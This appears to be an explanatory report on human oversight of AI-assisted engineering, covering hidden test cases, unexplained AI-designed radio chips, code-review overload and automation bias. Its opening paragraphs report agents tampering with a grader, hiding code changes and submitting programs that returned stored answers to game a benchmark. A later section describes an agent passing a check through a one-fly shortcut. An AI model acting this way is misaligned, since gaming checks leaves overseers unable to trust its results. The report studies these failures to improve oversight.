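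Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the verifier used its own clean copy of the checking code that the agent couldn't reach. Inkling edited a program that collects code changes so that it would hide some of them, and later undid the edit. Sol tried and failed to reconstruct hidden answers by guessing the numbers that had generated them.

Exploiting the task itself worked slightly better. In ten trials on the free-form parts, agents submitted programs that returned stored copies of the public examples, or pieces of them, instead of reading the new drawings. The researchers had expected something like this and set the task's zero point at the score such a copy would get. Six of the ten programs earned some reward. After conversion to points, three of those six scored zero and the other three scored between 3 and 21, until the researchers set them to zero as well.

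The verifier deserves more credit for these results than the agents do. The same attempts might succeed at a company that keeps the load case and pass criteria in a folder its agent can edit. In this benchmark, though, cheating was a much smaller problem than honest overconfidence. Removing the scores agents earned by cheating lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points.

### Who should choose the test cases

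If an agent chooses the test cases, fits the design to them and reports the results, its report will probably be too optimistic even if every number in it is correct. Someone else should therefore choose the cases used to decide whether to release a design, and the agent shouldn't see them. The best person to choose them is the one accountable for the product, with help from people who know how customers use it.

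For the pedal, the agent might receive two load cases, one with the rider standing in the middle and one with the rider on the outer edge. The head of development could withhold tests for a hard landing on one foot, a blow from a kerb, and steel at the weak end of what the supplier delivers. These tests are useful because they differ from the provided cases as real use does, whereas ten more riders on the outer edge would add very little.

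A test case is no longer hidden once the agent learns anything from it. If the pedal fails the kerb test and the result goes back to the agent, the agent will fit its next design to that kerb, and the company will need a new hidden case for its final decision. Testing on another case can take a long time. The fuller model that cut the stent's measured gain by almost half took 39 hours to simulate one redesign. Fitting designs to a known test also limits what a company can learn from a fixed set of formulas, such as the AI Engineer's Automated Reviewer, if the system searches thousands of designs for the highest score.

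People can miss cases too, and an agent may well think of some they have overlooked, but asking it first is risky. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent that randomly favoured one of two defensible options at each of several decisions. The specialists chose the option it favoured 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When they later justified their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They were choosing statistical methods, not load cases, but an engineer who starts from an agent's list of tests could easily miss whatever the agent missed. Engineers can quickly write down their own list before asking the agent what is missing.

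## Radio chips that work but cannot be explained

In recent years, computers have designed some radio chips that laboratories have built and measured, but whose human designers say they don't know why the shapes work. This makes it hard to decide what to test. An engineer who knows that a pedal's axle bends under load, for example, knows to test it with a heavy rider on the outer edge, but these chips offer no similar starting point. They are therefore a hard case for explainable design, the Jülich researchers' principle that the people responsible for a product should understand it well enough to judge its safety.

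### Inverse design, pixel by pixel

Radio-frequency chips send and receive the signals of phones, car radars and satellite links. Besides transistors, they contain flat metal structures that steer the signal, such as filters, which pass some frequencies and block others. Engineers usually start from a familiar layout and adjust its dimensions, as *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* describes. In inverse design, they instead specify the behaviour they want, and a program searches for a shape that produces it.

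A team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University, with colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, published such a method in *Nature Communications* in late 2024. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* explains that the team divided the chip's surface into squares 20 micrometres wide and treated the layout as a black-and-white image. A chip 300 micrometres across has 15 by 15 squares, so more than 10⁶⁷ patterns are possible. The researchers simulated example patterns and trained a neural network to predict how any pattern would transmit, reflect and radiate signals. A program then generated 4,000 random patterns, picked those whose predicted behaviour came closest to the target, altered them at random to make 4,000 new ones, and repeated this. Designing a chip of this size took about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods.

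The team fabricated a handful of the designs, which performed much as the network had predicted. Accounts differ on how the chips compare with human designs. Toohey (2026), in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, summarises a later article by Sengupta and reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Electronics For You writes more cautiously that the group's layouts matched experienced engineers' designs and sometimes outperformed them.

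Live Science quotes Sengupta as saying the structures "look randomly shaped" and that "Humans cannot really understand them." A co-author, Uday Khankhoje, said they "ran counter to the usual rules of thumb and human intuition". The group has since added reinforcement learning and a diffusion model, the type of system used to generate images.

The network that predicts a layout's performance is a weak point in such methods. *K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026) shows a layout in which one extra pixel of metal substantially changes how much signal gets through. A network trained on examples tends to smooth over such jumps, so a program searching for the best predicted score can choose a shape that fails in a full simulation. *Machine Learning Assisted Inverse Design of Pixelated mmWave Patch Antennas* (2026) reports full simulations of four finished antennas, three of which came close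 to the prediction. Saha and colleagues run the full simulator while the layout is still taking shape. They simulate several candidates, estimate which changes bring the response closer to the target, and use those estimates to correct each candidate.

### A simple search with a baffling result

Chips designed without a neural network can be just as hard to explain. Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California (USC) produced such chips with a program that makes random changes to a layout. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes how the program starts from a readable shape such as a spiral, on up to seven layers of metal, and adds or removes one pixel at a time. It runs a full simulation after each change and keeps the change only if performance improved. The program considers only layouts that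 existing factories can make, and Tower Semiconductor has manufactured the chips.

Anyone can follow this procedure, but an engineer who replayed the whole search would learn only that each change had raised the score. Chenna says no one can yet explain why the shapes work, and Hashemi, who has designed such chips by hand for nearly 30 years, can't say why the computer's versions are better. Research that makes the algorithm more transparent would not help them explain the designs.

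Still, engineers can predict how the metal structures will behave, because a simulator can solve Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism, for a strange shape as well as for a conventional one. The metal also responds linearly, so its response to a complicated signal is the sum of its responses to the signal's individual frequencies. Measuring the response at every frequency in a band therefore covers every signal in that band. Transistors are harder to test this way because they distort strong signals. For the metal, at least, engineers lack only an explanation that a person could hold in mind and reason from.

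### A circuit that depended on its chip

Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex produced a circuit that nobody could explain or simulate (*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, 1996). He used a chip whose small logic cells a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. The circuit had to tell two tones apart, giving a steady output of 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 cells and had no clock. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, whereas one cycle of the tones lasts a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of a second, and many people thought the task impossible.

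Thompson's program started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten bursts of sound over five seconds and scored the output. It then made the next generation from the better strings, with random changes. The last stray errors disappeared around generation 4,100, and the run ended at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed each cell's output at a constant value, one cell at a time, and left it fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells had to stay free. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output. The output of one cell was not connected to anything, yet fixing it severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that neighbouring cells influenced each other through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

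During the run, the program had carried out roughly 250,000 evaluations, all with the chip within about 5 degrees of 31°C. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At each of these temperatures, the output sometimes flickered to the wrong value for one of the two tones. Even a million more evaluations within the original temperature range would not have revealed this problem.

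The circuit also depended on its location on the chip. When Thompson loaded it into another area of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final generation worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored full performance. The original circuit also worked less well on a different chip of the same model.

Later analysis explained much of the circuit, but not how it measured time. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate components reproduced its behaviour, so the timing apparently relied on some physical property of that type of chip. The analysis did show that the whole circuit returns to the same fixed state whenever the input goes high, so it is very unlikely to run well for months and then become erratic. An engineer could rely on that finding without knowing how the timing works.

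### What an explanation can cover

People who ask for an explanation of a design may want to know how it came about, why it works, when it will fail, or why the alternatives were rejected. A satellite navigation antenna described in *From Prompt to Prototype* (Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues, 2026) contrasts with the two unexplained designs. An agent running on Claude Fable 5 designed it from standard components in about two hours. The researchers have simulated it but not yet built it.

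| What an engineer might ask | USC radio chips | Thompson's circuit | Satellite antenna |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the design come about? | Random changes, kept if the simulated result improved | Variation and selection over 5,000 generations | Scripts and a series of reasoned decisions |
| Why does it work? | Unknown | Partly known, except for the timing | Textbook principles |
| When will it fail? | Open to simulation, for conditions somebody thinks of | Measured for a few temperatures and locations | Simulated against the specification |
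| Why did the alternatives lose? | They scored worse | They scored worse | Calculated comparisons of materials and filters |

Judging whether a design is safe always depends on knowing the conditions under which it will fail. Before releasing a pedal, the head of development needs to know which loads, temperatures and material faults would break the axle, and how far normal use is from those conditions.

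Knowing why a design works is valuable mainly because it helps engineers find the conditions it depends on. If an axle carries the rider by bending, its strength depends on the diameter, the steel and the rider's position, and an engineer knows to vary all three. There was no such list for Thompson's circuit, and nobody would have guessed from the wiring diagram that a cell whose output led nowhere was essential.

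How the agent arrived at the design matters less for safety, because a careful process and a random search can each produce good or bad parts. The design history still helps an auditor check that nobody loosened a test along the way.

The reasons for rejecting an alternative matter when the choice traded safety against something else. If an agent rejected a thicker axle because it weighed 20 grams more, the head of development should hear about it, because somebody has to decide whether saving 20 grams was worth the lost strength. "It scored worse" is a poor answer because the score already reflects a judgment about how to balance weight against strength.

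### Ways to make a design easier to judge

The easiest measure is to record the agent's reasons for a choice, and the calculation behind them, when it makes the choice. The antenna agent first modelled an ordinary circuit board material and found a radiation efficiency of 28%. A more specialised material raised this to 78%, so the agent chose it. When the engineer later asked for a filter, the agent picked one that lost about 3% more of the wanted signal than the alternative but suppressed interference from phones and Wi-Fi 2.5 to 5 times better. A reviewer can rerun both comparisons, which isn't possible with an explanation the agent writes afterwards, like the confession at PocketOS.

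People also have to be able to read the design. The agent's first circuit diagram was complete but useless for human review, because the components sat on a regular grid and only labels showed what connected to what. The engineer asked for a conventional drawing in which the signal flows across the page. The agent redrew it and compared the two diagrams' lists of connections to confirm that the circuit hadn't changed, so making it readable didn't reduce performance.

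Human reviewers then found faults in the agent's model of the board. For example, the conductors at one transistor formed a T-junction on the board but a crossing in the simulation. Heinrichs and colleagues conclude that expert oversight remained essential, but they did not test whether the clearer drawing helped the engineer find such faults. To measure that, researchers could plant faults in a set of designs, give half of the engineers an explanation, and count the faults each group finds and the faulty designs it approves. The second count is needed because a fluent explanation might make engineers more trusting without helping them notice faults.

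Another option is to link each feature to the requirement it serves. The software engineers interviewed by Shah and colleagues wanted this more than any other improvement. It works for the antenna, whose filter is meant to block interference, but not for the pixelated chips, because no single square has its own function.

Thompson's method of disabling one part at a time is a partial substitute, since it shows which parts matter even when nobody knows why. But it can miss small effects. Disabling any one of several cells in a corner of the circuit made too little difference for the automatic test to detect, while disabling all of them made a noticeable one. Thompson had to watch the output on a screen for minutes at a time to tell which of these cells mattered. An engineer could make a similar mistake with a pedal. If two ribs can each carry the other's load, removing either one changes little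 in the simulation, so both look unnecessary.

A sensitivity study changes the design or its surroundings slightly and measures the effect. For a chip with 225 squares, flipping each square once takes 225 simulations. If each simulation takes four minutes, about as long as the antenna's detailed simulations took, that is 15 hours of computing. Flipping every possible pair would take 25,200 simulations, or 70 days.

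The results can vary a good deal between designs. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* states that its inverse-designed devices keep performing well despite small variations in manufacturing. This is consistent with one extra pixel disrupting the other layout, since a whole pixel is a much bigger change than a slightly blurred edge. A company would have to run the study on its own chip to know how sensitive that chip is.

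Engineers can also ask for a simpler design from the start. Saha and colleagues describe a standard way to do this, in which the program minimises

½‖y − E(x)‖² + λR(x)

Here x is the layout, y the response the engineer wants and E(x) the response the simulator calculates, so the first term measures how far the design misses its target. R(x) penalizes undesirable features such as ragged edges or scattered fragments, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. At λ = 0, only performance counts. As λ rises, the shapes become tidier but may perform less well. The drop in performance could be small, because many different layouts produce nearly the same response and some are much easier to interpret than others. Saha and colleagues warn that λ can be difficult to choose.

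An even stricter approach restricts the agent to familiar types of circuit. In *TACS-RF*, Liang and Nagulu (2026) gave earlier publications, example layouts and a written design guide to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and had it design a 240 to 251 gigahertz transmitter. The guide required the agent to stop for a person's approval after designing the individual blocks, completing the circuit diagram, and running the last simulations with realistic components. Its final tasks included checking the voltages at every transistor against the safe limits across the full tuning range. The work took less than a week, compared with two to three months for a similar manual design.

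In simulation, the transmitter delivers 3.2 to 4.3 milliwatts. One of the published designs the agent had for reference delivers 3.5 to 5.2 milliwatts and uses slightly more power. A transmitter made of familiar building blocks can therefore be competitive, at least in simulation. Liang and Nagulu designed no free-form version of the same transmitter, so we can't tell from their results how much performance an engineer gives up for a circuit that colleagues can follow.

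### When testing can replace understanding

Much of established engineering supports the view that thorough testing is enough. Engineers choose an axle's diameter using fatigue curves, which come from loading many steel samples until they break, and they don't need to know where the first crack will form. Human radio design was never fully explained either. Electronics For You cites the field's reputation as a "dark art" that depends on experience and intuition. It would be odd to reject a chip because its designer can't explain it if the chip it replaces was also designed by intuition.

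Tests also let a company estimate an upper limit on the failure rate, which an explanation of how the chip works can't provide. If it tests 3,000 randomly chosen chips and none fails, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would fail under the same conditions.

The difficulty is that a measured failure rate holds only "under the same conditions". Thompson's quarter of a million evaluations would have produced a very low failure rate for a chip at 31°C. To address this, Thompson planned to evaluate each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages, and to reward only circuits that worked on all of them. Thompson acknowledged that no such set-up could cover every combination, but thought circuits would probably generalise to the rest.

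This plan strengthens the case for testing, but it also shows how much understanding testing requires. Thompson chose temperature, voltage and batch because anyone who works with silicon knows that its properties vary with them. People can know this about the material and its surroundings even when they cannot explain the design. Testing can replace an explanation of the design if people know the surroundings well enough to list what could go wrong there.

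Tests can probably cover the relevant conditions for a filter inside a phone, which include frequency, temperature, manufacturing variations and the parts next to it, and a failure means a dropped call. A bicycle pedal has to withstand riders who jump off kerbs, leave the bicycle in salt spray for a winter or stand on one side to reach a branch. No test programme covers all of that, and a failure can put someone in hospital. An engineer therefore has good reason to choose a pedal whose load path they can trace over a strange one that is 10% lighter.

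Understanding a chip also saves work when something changes. If the factory switches to a thicker metal layer, an engineer who understands the filter can tell which measurements to repeat, while the owner of an unexplained chip has to repeat them all. A chip's use can also change. Some of Chenna's amplifiers operate at frequencies used for both fast wireless links and car radar. A company that has tested one thoroughly for a phone would have to draw up a new list of conditions before putting it in a radar that triggers a car's brakes.

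## A software firm that doubled its output: can human reviewers keep up?

Engineers need time to trace a load path or list the conditions a test should cover, and they have less time for each design as agents produce more of them. Software companies already face this problem. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed one company from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of code changes that the company attributed to AI rose from almost zero to about 90%.

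### An order to produce twice as much

The company sells customer support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product. The company paid for the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and set no limit on their use.

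He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated AI's effect, because early adopters had already been more productive than the others.

Output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In the researchers' main estimate, AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell how much of it also came from AI. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

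### Where the reviews went

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of changes with | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
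| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares hide an increase in effort. For every 100 changes before the order, there were about 310 at the end. Reviewers commented on roughly 39 of the first 100 and 65 of the later 310, so they wrote comments on about two thirds more changes than before. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. (A silent approval may follow a careful reading, and a comment may be trivial, so this is only a rough guide to attention.)

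Reviewers don't seem to have approved AI code more readily than other code. AI-attributed changes drew about 9% more comments than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. They needed no more rounds of revision. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, also suggests that reviewers are no less careful with code labelled as AI-generated.

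Thorough reviews remained slower than before the volume rose. Back then, nine in ten changes that received review comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Delays across all changes eased again in 2026 because fewer changes had a thorough review.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a smaller difference in AI research projects, where people typically reviewed AI changes 8.1 percentage points less often than other changes. That gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few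 prolific people may account for it.

### What a stable revert rate can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts (which undo a merged change, usually because it broke something) declined slightly at the company. He and colleagues also found that authors were more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-attributed change than after merging other changes. But these authors also opened more new features, and the two increases differed by only 0.3 percentage points. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

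They are weaker evidence that reviewers still catch mistakes, because the number of reverted changes can grow while their share stays constant. If developers revert 2% of changes, 1,000 changes produce 20 reverts and 3,100 produce 62, and customers experience all 62. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, and the researchers can't tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that developers modify agent-written code less often than human-written code, but that more of those modifications are corrections.

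The revert rate also excludes faults that nobody has noticed yet, such as a security hole or code that will be hard to maintain. A stable revert rate might mean that the automated reviewers were good substitutes, that AI wrote better code, that human reviewers had never caught many serious faults, or that unnoticed faults were accumulating. The company's data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, and they include no record of outages.

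A pedal maker would learn even less from such a figure. Its nearest equivalent of a revert is a recall, and a fatigue crack may take two years to appear, so a flat recall rate ten months after the company doubled its output would be almost meaningless.

### The arithmetic of review

If a reviewer has h hours a week and n changes arrive, the time for each change in minutes is

m = 60h / n

Suppose a reviewer sets aside five hours a week and receives ten changes. Then the number doubles, and each change grows as the median one did at the company:

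| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours available per week | 5 | 5 |
| Changes per week | 10 | 20 |
| Lines per change | 35 | 61 |
| Minutes per change | 30 | 15 |
| Seconds per line | 51 | 15 |
| Hours needed to keep the old pace per line | 5 | 17.4 |

The hours and the number of changes per week are assumptions, and reading time doesn't always grow with length. But the table shows why a doubling can be worse than it sounds. This reviewer would need 52 minutes per change, and more than two working days a week, to read as closely as before.

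Suppose that one change in ten contains a serious fault, and that the reviewer catches 60% of these faults in half an hour but only 40% in a quarter of an hour. The number of faults missed each week then rises from 0.4 to 1.2. To bring it back to 0.4, the agent's rate of serious faults would have to fall to one change in thirty. Agents may well improve that much, but the reviewer would then have to stay alert through dozens of sound changes for a fault that appears about once every week and a half.

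### Checking work that looks right

Automation bias makes this difficult in two ways. People may follow incorrect advice, which researchers call an error of commission, or miss a problem the machine didn't flag, an error of omission (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). An engineer makes the first error by accepting an axle that the agent wrongly calls safe, and the second by failing to check a screw thread that the agent's report doesn't mention.

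The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Participants with a favourable attitude towards AI also made fewer corrections.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people oversee a coding agent. They gave 36 programmers six tasks each, and in two of them the agent's code contained a fault that the available tests didn't reveal. The programmers knew the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

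Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This fits the arithmetic above, although some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the fault. Programmers with advanced skill in the programming language fixed 57% of the faults and beginners fixed 17%, but those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

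Programmers seemed to be more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task with a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer's alertness after a failure may not last beyond the next correct task.

Reviewers may still miss errors when they have less to check. Some researchers have proposed that people review assertions, short statements in code about what must be true of a program's result, instead of the whole program. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge such assertions. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance level, and were equally confident about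 both.

One example in the paper shows how a wrong assertion can look right. A program should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The assertion skips every pair with equal values, when it should only skip comparing a list entry with itself. As a result, it leaves out the closest pairs possible, such as 3 and 3.

Written explanations of the assertions brought no overall benefit, and poor ones lowered accuracy compared with good ones. They also made people more confident than no explanation did. According to *Trusting the Tool*, earlier research found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A drawing of the pedal with the load marked on the axle would probably make checking that easy, while three pages of fluent reasoning would not.

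There is less evidence on mechanical design. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), mechanical designers used AI-based generative design for a mounting bracket, and most of the brackets they submitted were unusable. Some were too heavy or too weak, and others left too little room around the bolt holes to mount them. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025) found that engineers' choices among AI-generated designs depended on whether they saw pictures, performance figures or both. Neither result shows what share of an agent's hidden faults a practising engineer would catch.

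Professionals may do better than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome, and the effect was weak or absent when experts did realistic tasks. But expertise doesn't fully protect against the bias. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, notes that the evidence on time pressure is also mixed. Halving the minutes per change therefore won't always make automation bias worse.

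### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

People who must approve an agent's actions one by one often stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions. The deletion command at PocketOS was just as hard to read.

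People who approve an agent's requests automatically don't necessarily trust it, and they may still be watching it. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they stopped reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue and too much information. Experienced Claude Code users rely more on automatic approval but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Some of them may have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work.

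In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the damage builds up over time. They start from the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare cases it can't handle. Suppose an engineer approves an agent's pedal axles for three years without calculating one. When the agent finally makes an unusual mistake, the company depends on a skill the engineer has hardly used in that time.

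Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these make the next reviewer less careful. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

Experiments support the short-term part of their argument better than the long-term part. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and developers write one short program themselves and produce another with a language model. The researchers then planted faults in both. Participants found 11% more faults in the code they had written themselves, and worked 20% faster. Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar software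 library. Those with AI help scored lower on a later quiz. Another experiment, with 21 participants, found no major difference in understanding.

These studies show that people often understand less of the work they delegate. They were far too short to show whether experienced engineers lose skills over several years. Such a loss is still plausible, and a company that waits for proof may by then have few people left who can do the work unaided.

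Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions across a changing plan. Dissanayake and colleagues' results give the objection some support. After the programmers saw how their first three solutions had performed, the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. But their confidence hardly changed, and few reviewers at work ever learn which faults they missed.

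### A fruit fly that stood in for the others

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh put more of the responsibility on the companies that build and deploy agents. (Samir Passi co-wrote both critiques, so they are not independent.) They say that effective oversight requires knowing what the agent can do, seeing what it is doing, being able to control its behaviour, and having the chance to intervene in time. In the systems they observed, builders tended to provide a pause button or approval prompt but neglect to help people understand what the agent could do or see what it was doing. Without that information, a pause button is of little use because people can't tell when to press it.

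The main evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on its own routine tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked. A pedal axle could pass in the same way if an agent put the load in the wrong place and a second mistake cancelled the first.

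Examining an agent's steps also takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about presidents' birthplaces. Their log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

One of the laboratory's scientists had a quicker check for another task, in which the agent analysed how flies walk. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions. If they didn't, an earlier step had gone wrong. The check was quick because he already knew how a fly walks. But an error that shifted every label by one video frame could leave the plot looking normal.

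Passi and Singh want builders to show users a few such cues instead of everything the agent does, let them click on a result to see the steps behind it, and give them clear ways to set limits in advance. Companies that deploy agents should secure access to the logs, decide who may stop an agent, and give that person time and training. The fieldwork gives good reasons why these measures might help, but Passi and Singh did not test them.

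### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues group their own proposals into six kinds:

| Remedy | Example for the pedal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The engineer writes down an expected axle diameter before seeing the agent's | Deciding first reduces over-reliance, but users may dislike it |
| Better-chosen decisions | The agent groups related changes and asks only about important ones | Too many prompts led users to approve everything automatically |
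| Monitoring the review | The company plants a known fault to see whether anyone finds it | Programmers who caught hidden faults had spent longer on the task |
| Training and practice | Engineers regularly size an axle without AI | People found more faults in code they had written themselves |
| Workload | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks | Mostly research on fatigue in other kinds of work |
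| Role design | The reviewer's pay doesn't depend on how many designs pass | Automation bias seems to vary with accountability |

Most of this evidence is indirect, showing that a problem exists or that a remedy worked in another setting. Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of the whole package. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to meet the measure instead of reviewing carefully. For example, if a manager sets a minimum review time, reviewers may leave the review open on their screens while they do something else.

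Planted faults seem the most useful of these remedies because they would let the company measure the share of faults that reviewers catch, which is missing from the arithmetic above. They also give reviewers practice when real faults are rare, and feedback on what they missed. The company must make sure to remove every planted fault before release.

A fresh reviewer may be more alert but knows less about the design, a drawback of rotation that the table leaves out. For the pedal, it would make sense to rotate people between reviewing and designing, so that they get a rest from reviewing and keep up the skill that reviewing needs.

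### Spending attention where it matters

A company can also review some changes less thoroughly than others. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without a human review. If the reviewer in the example spends the full 52 minutes on each of the four riskiest of the 20 weekly changes, about six minutes remain for each of the others. The pedal company might treat any change to the axle, the thread or the material as high-risk, and a new colour for the reflector as low-risk.

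This could also make the work more bearable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with expertise in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses.

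The danger is sorting the changes wrongly. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 13% of the developers surveyed already used AI to decide which pull requests deserved their attention. If the AI overlooks the risk in a change, the reviewer may never open it. A fixed list written by engineers is safer, but somebody should still read a few low-risk changes at random to check the list.

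Automated checks can remove many faults before a person looks. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a system in which fixed checks and an AI reviewer stopped 64 of 65 planted defects. Without the AI reviewer, most of the defects got through. The system's developers also wrote the test. The AI models that caught the most defects also rejected sound changes most often.

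Other results are less encouraging. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer always found all five textbook bugs, but its detection rate for bugs that required domain knowledge ranged from 0% to 100%. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that tests written by language models caught at most about 30% of the faults in AI-written code, even after the researchers corrected the tests. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found a larger number of minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. A company should therefore use automated checks for routine faults and reserve its engineers for questions that depend on how people use the product.

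Splitting a 61-line change into three makes each part easier to understand, but reviewers still have to read all 61 lines. Splitting can also hide a fault that arises only when the parts work together. Limiting the number of changes an agent may have waiting for review would reduce the load more reliably, but the firm would lose some of the extra output.

Requiring a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change would use up the time of the scarcest reviewers. The sample in He and colleagues' study included 163 developers in the most junior group and 181 at senior, staff or principal level. If each junior developer produced the company's average of 44 changes a month, and 90% of them involved AI, each senior engineer would receive about eight a week. Reviewing them would take roughly seven hours, at 52 minutes each. The rule could work if the company freed almost a full day a week for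 each senior engineer to do this, but otherwise it would mainly add to the silent approvals.

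## The engineer's seal: who answers for AI-assisted plans

A licensed engineer in the United States who approves a building plan without reading it may have to answer to a state licensing board, while a senior developer who approves code without reading it may never have to explain why. In Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered what engineers owe their clients and the public when AI has drafted the work. The engineering newsletter PE Matters (2025) announced the ruling in September 2025.

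### What a seal certifies

Each US state licenses its own professional engineers. A licensed engineer has a personal seal with their name and licence number, and public authorities generally accept plans for buildings, bridges and similar works only if an engineer has sealed them. By sealing a plan, the engineer certifies that they directed the work and takes professional responsibility for it. A sealed plan can still contain mistakes, but the seal identifies a person who must be able to explain the plan and whom the state can discipline.

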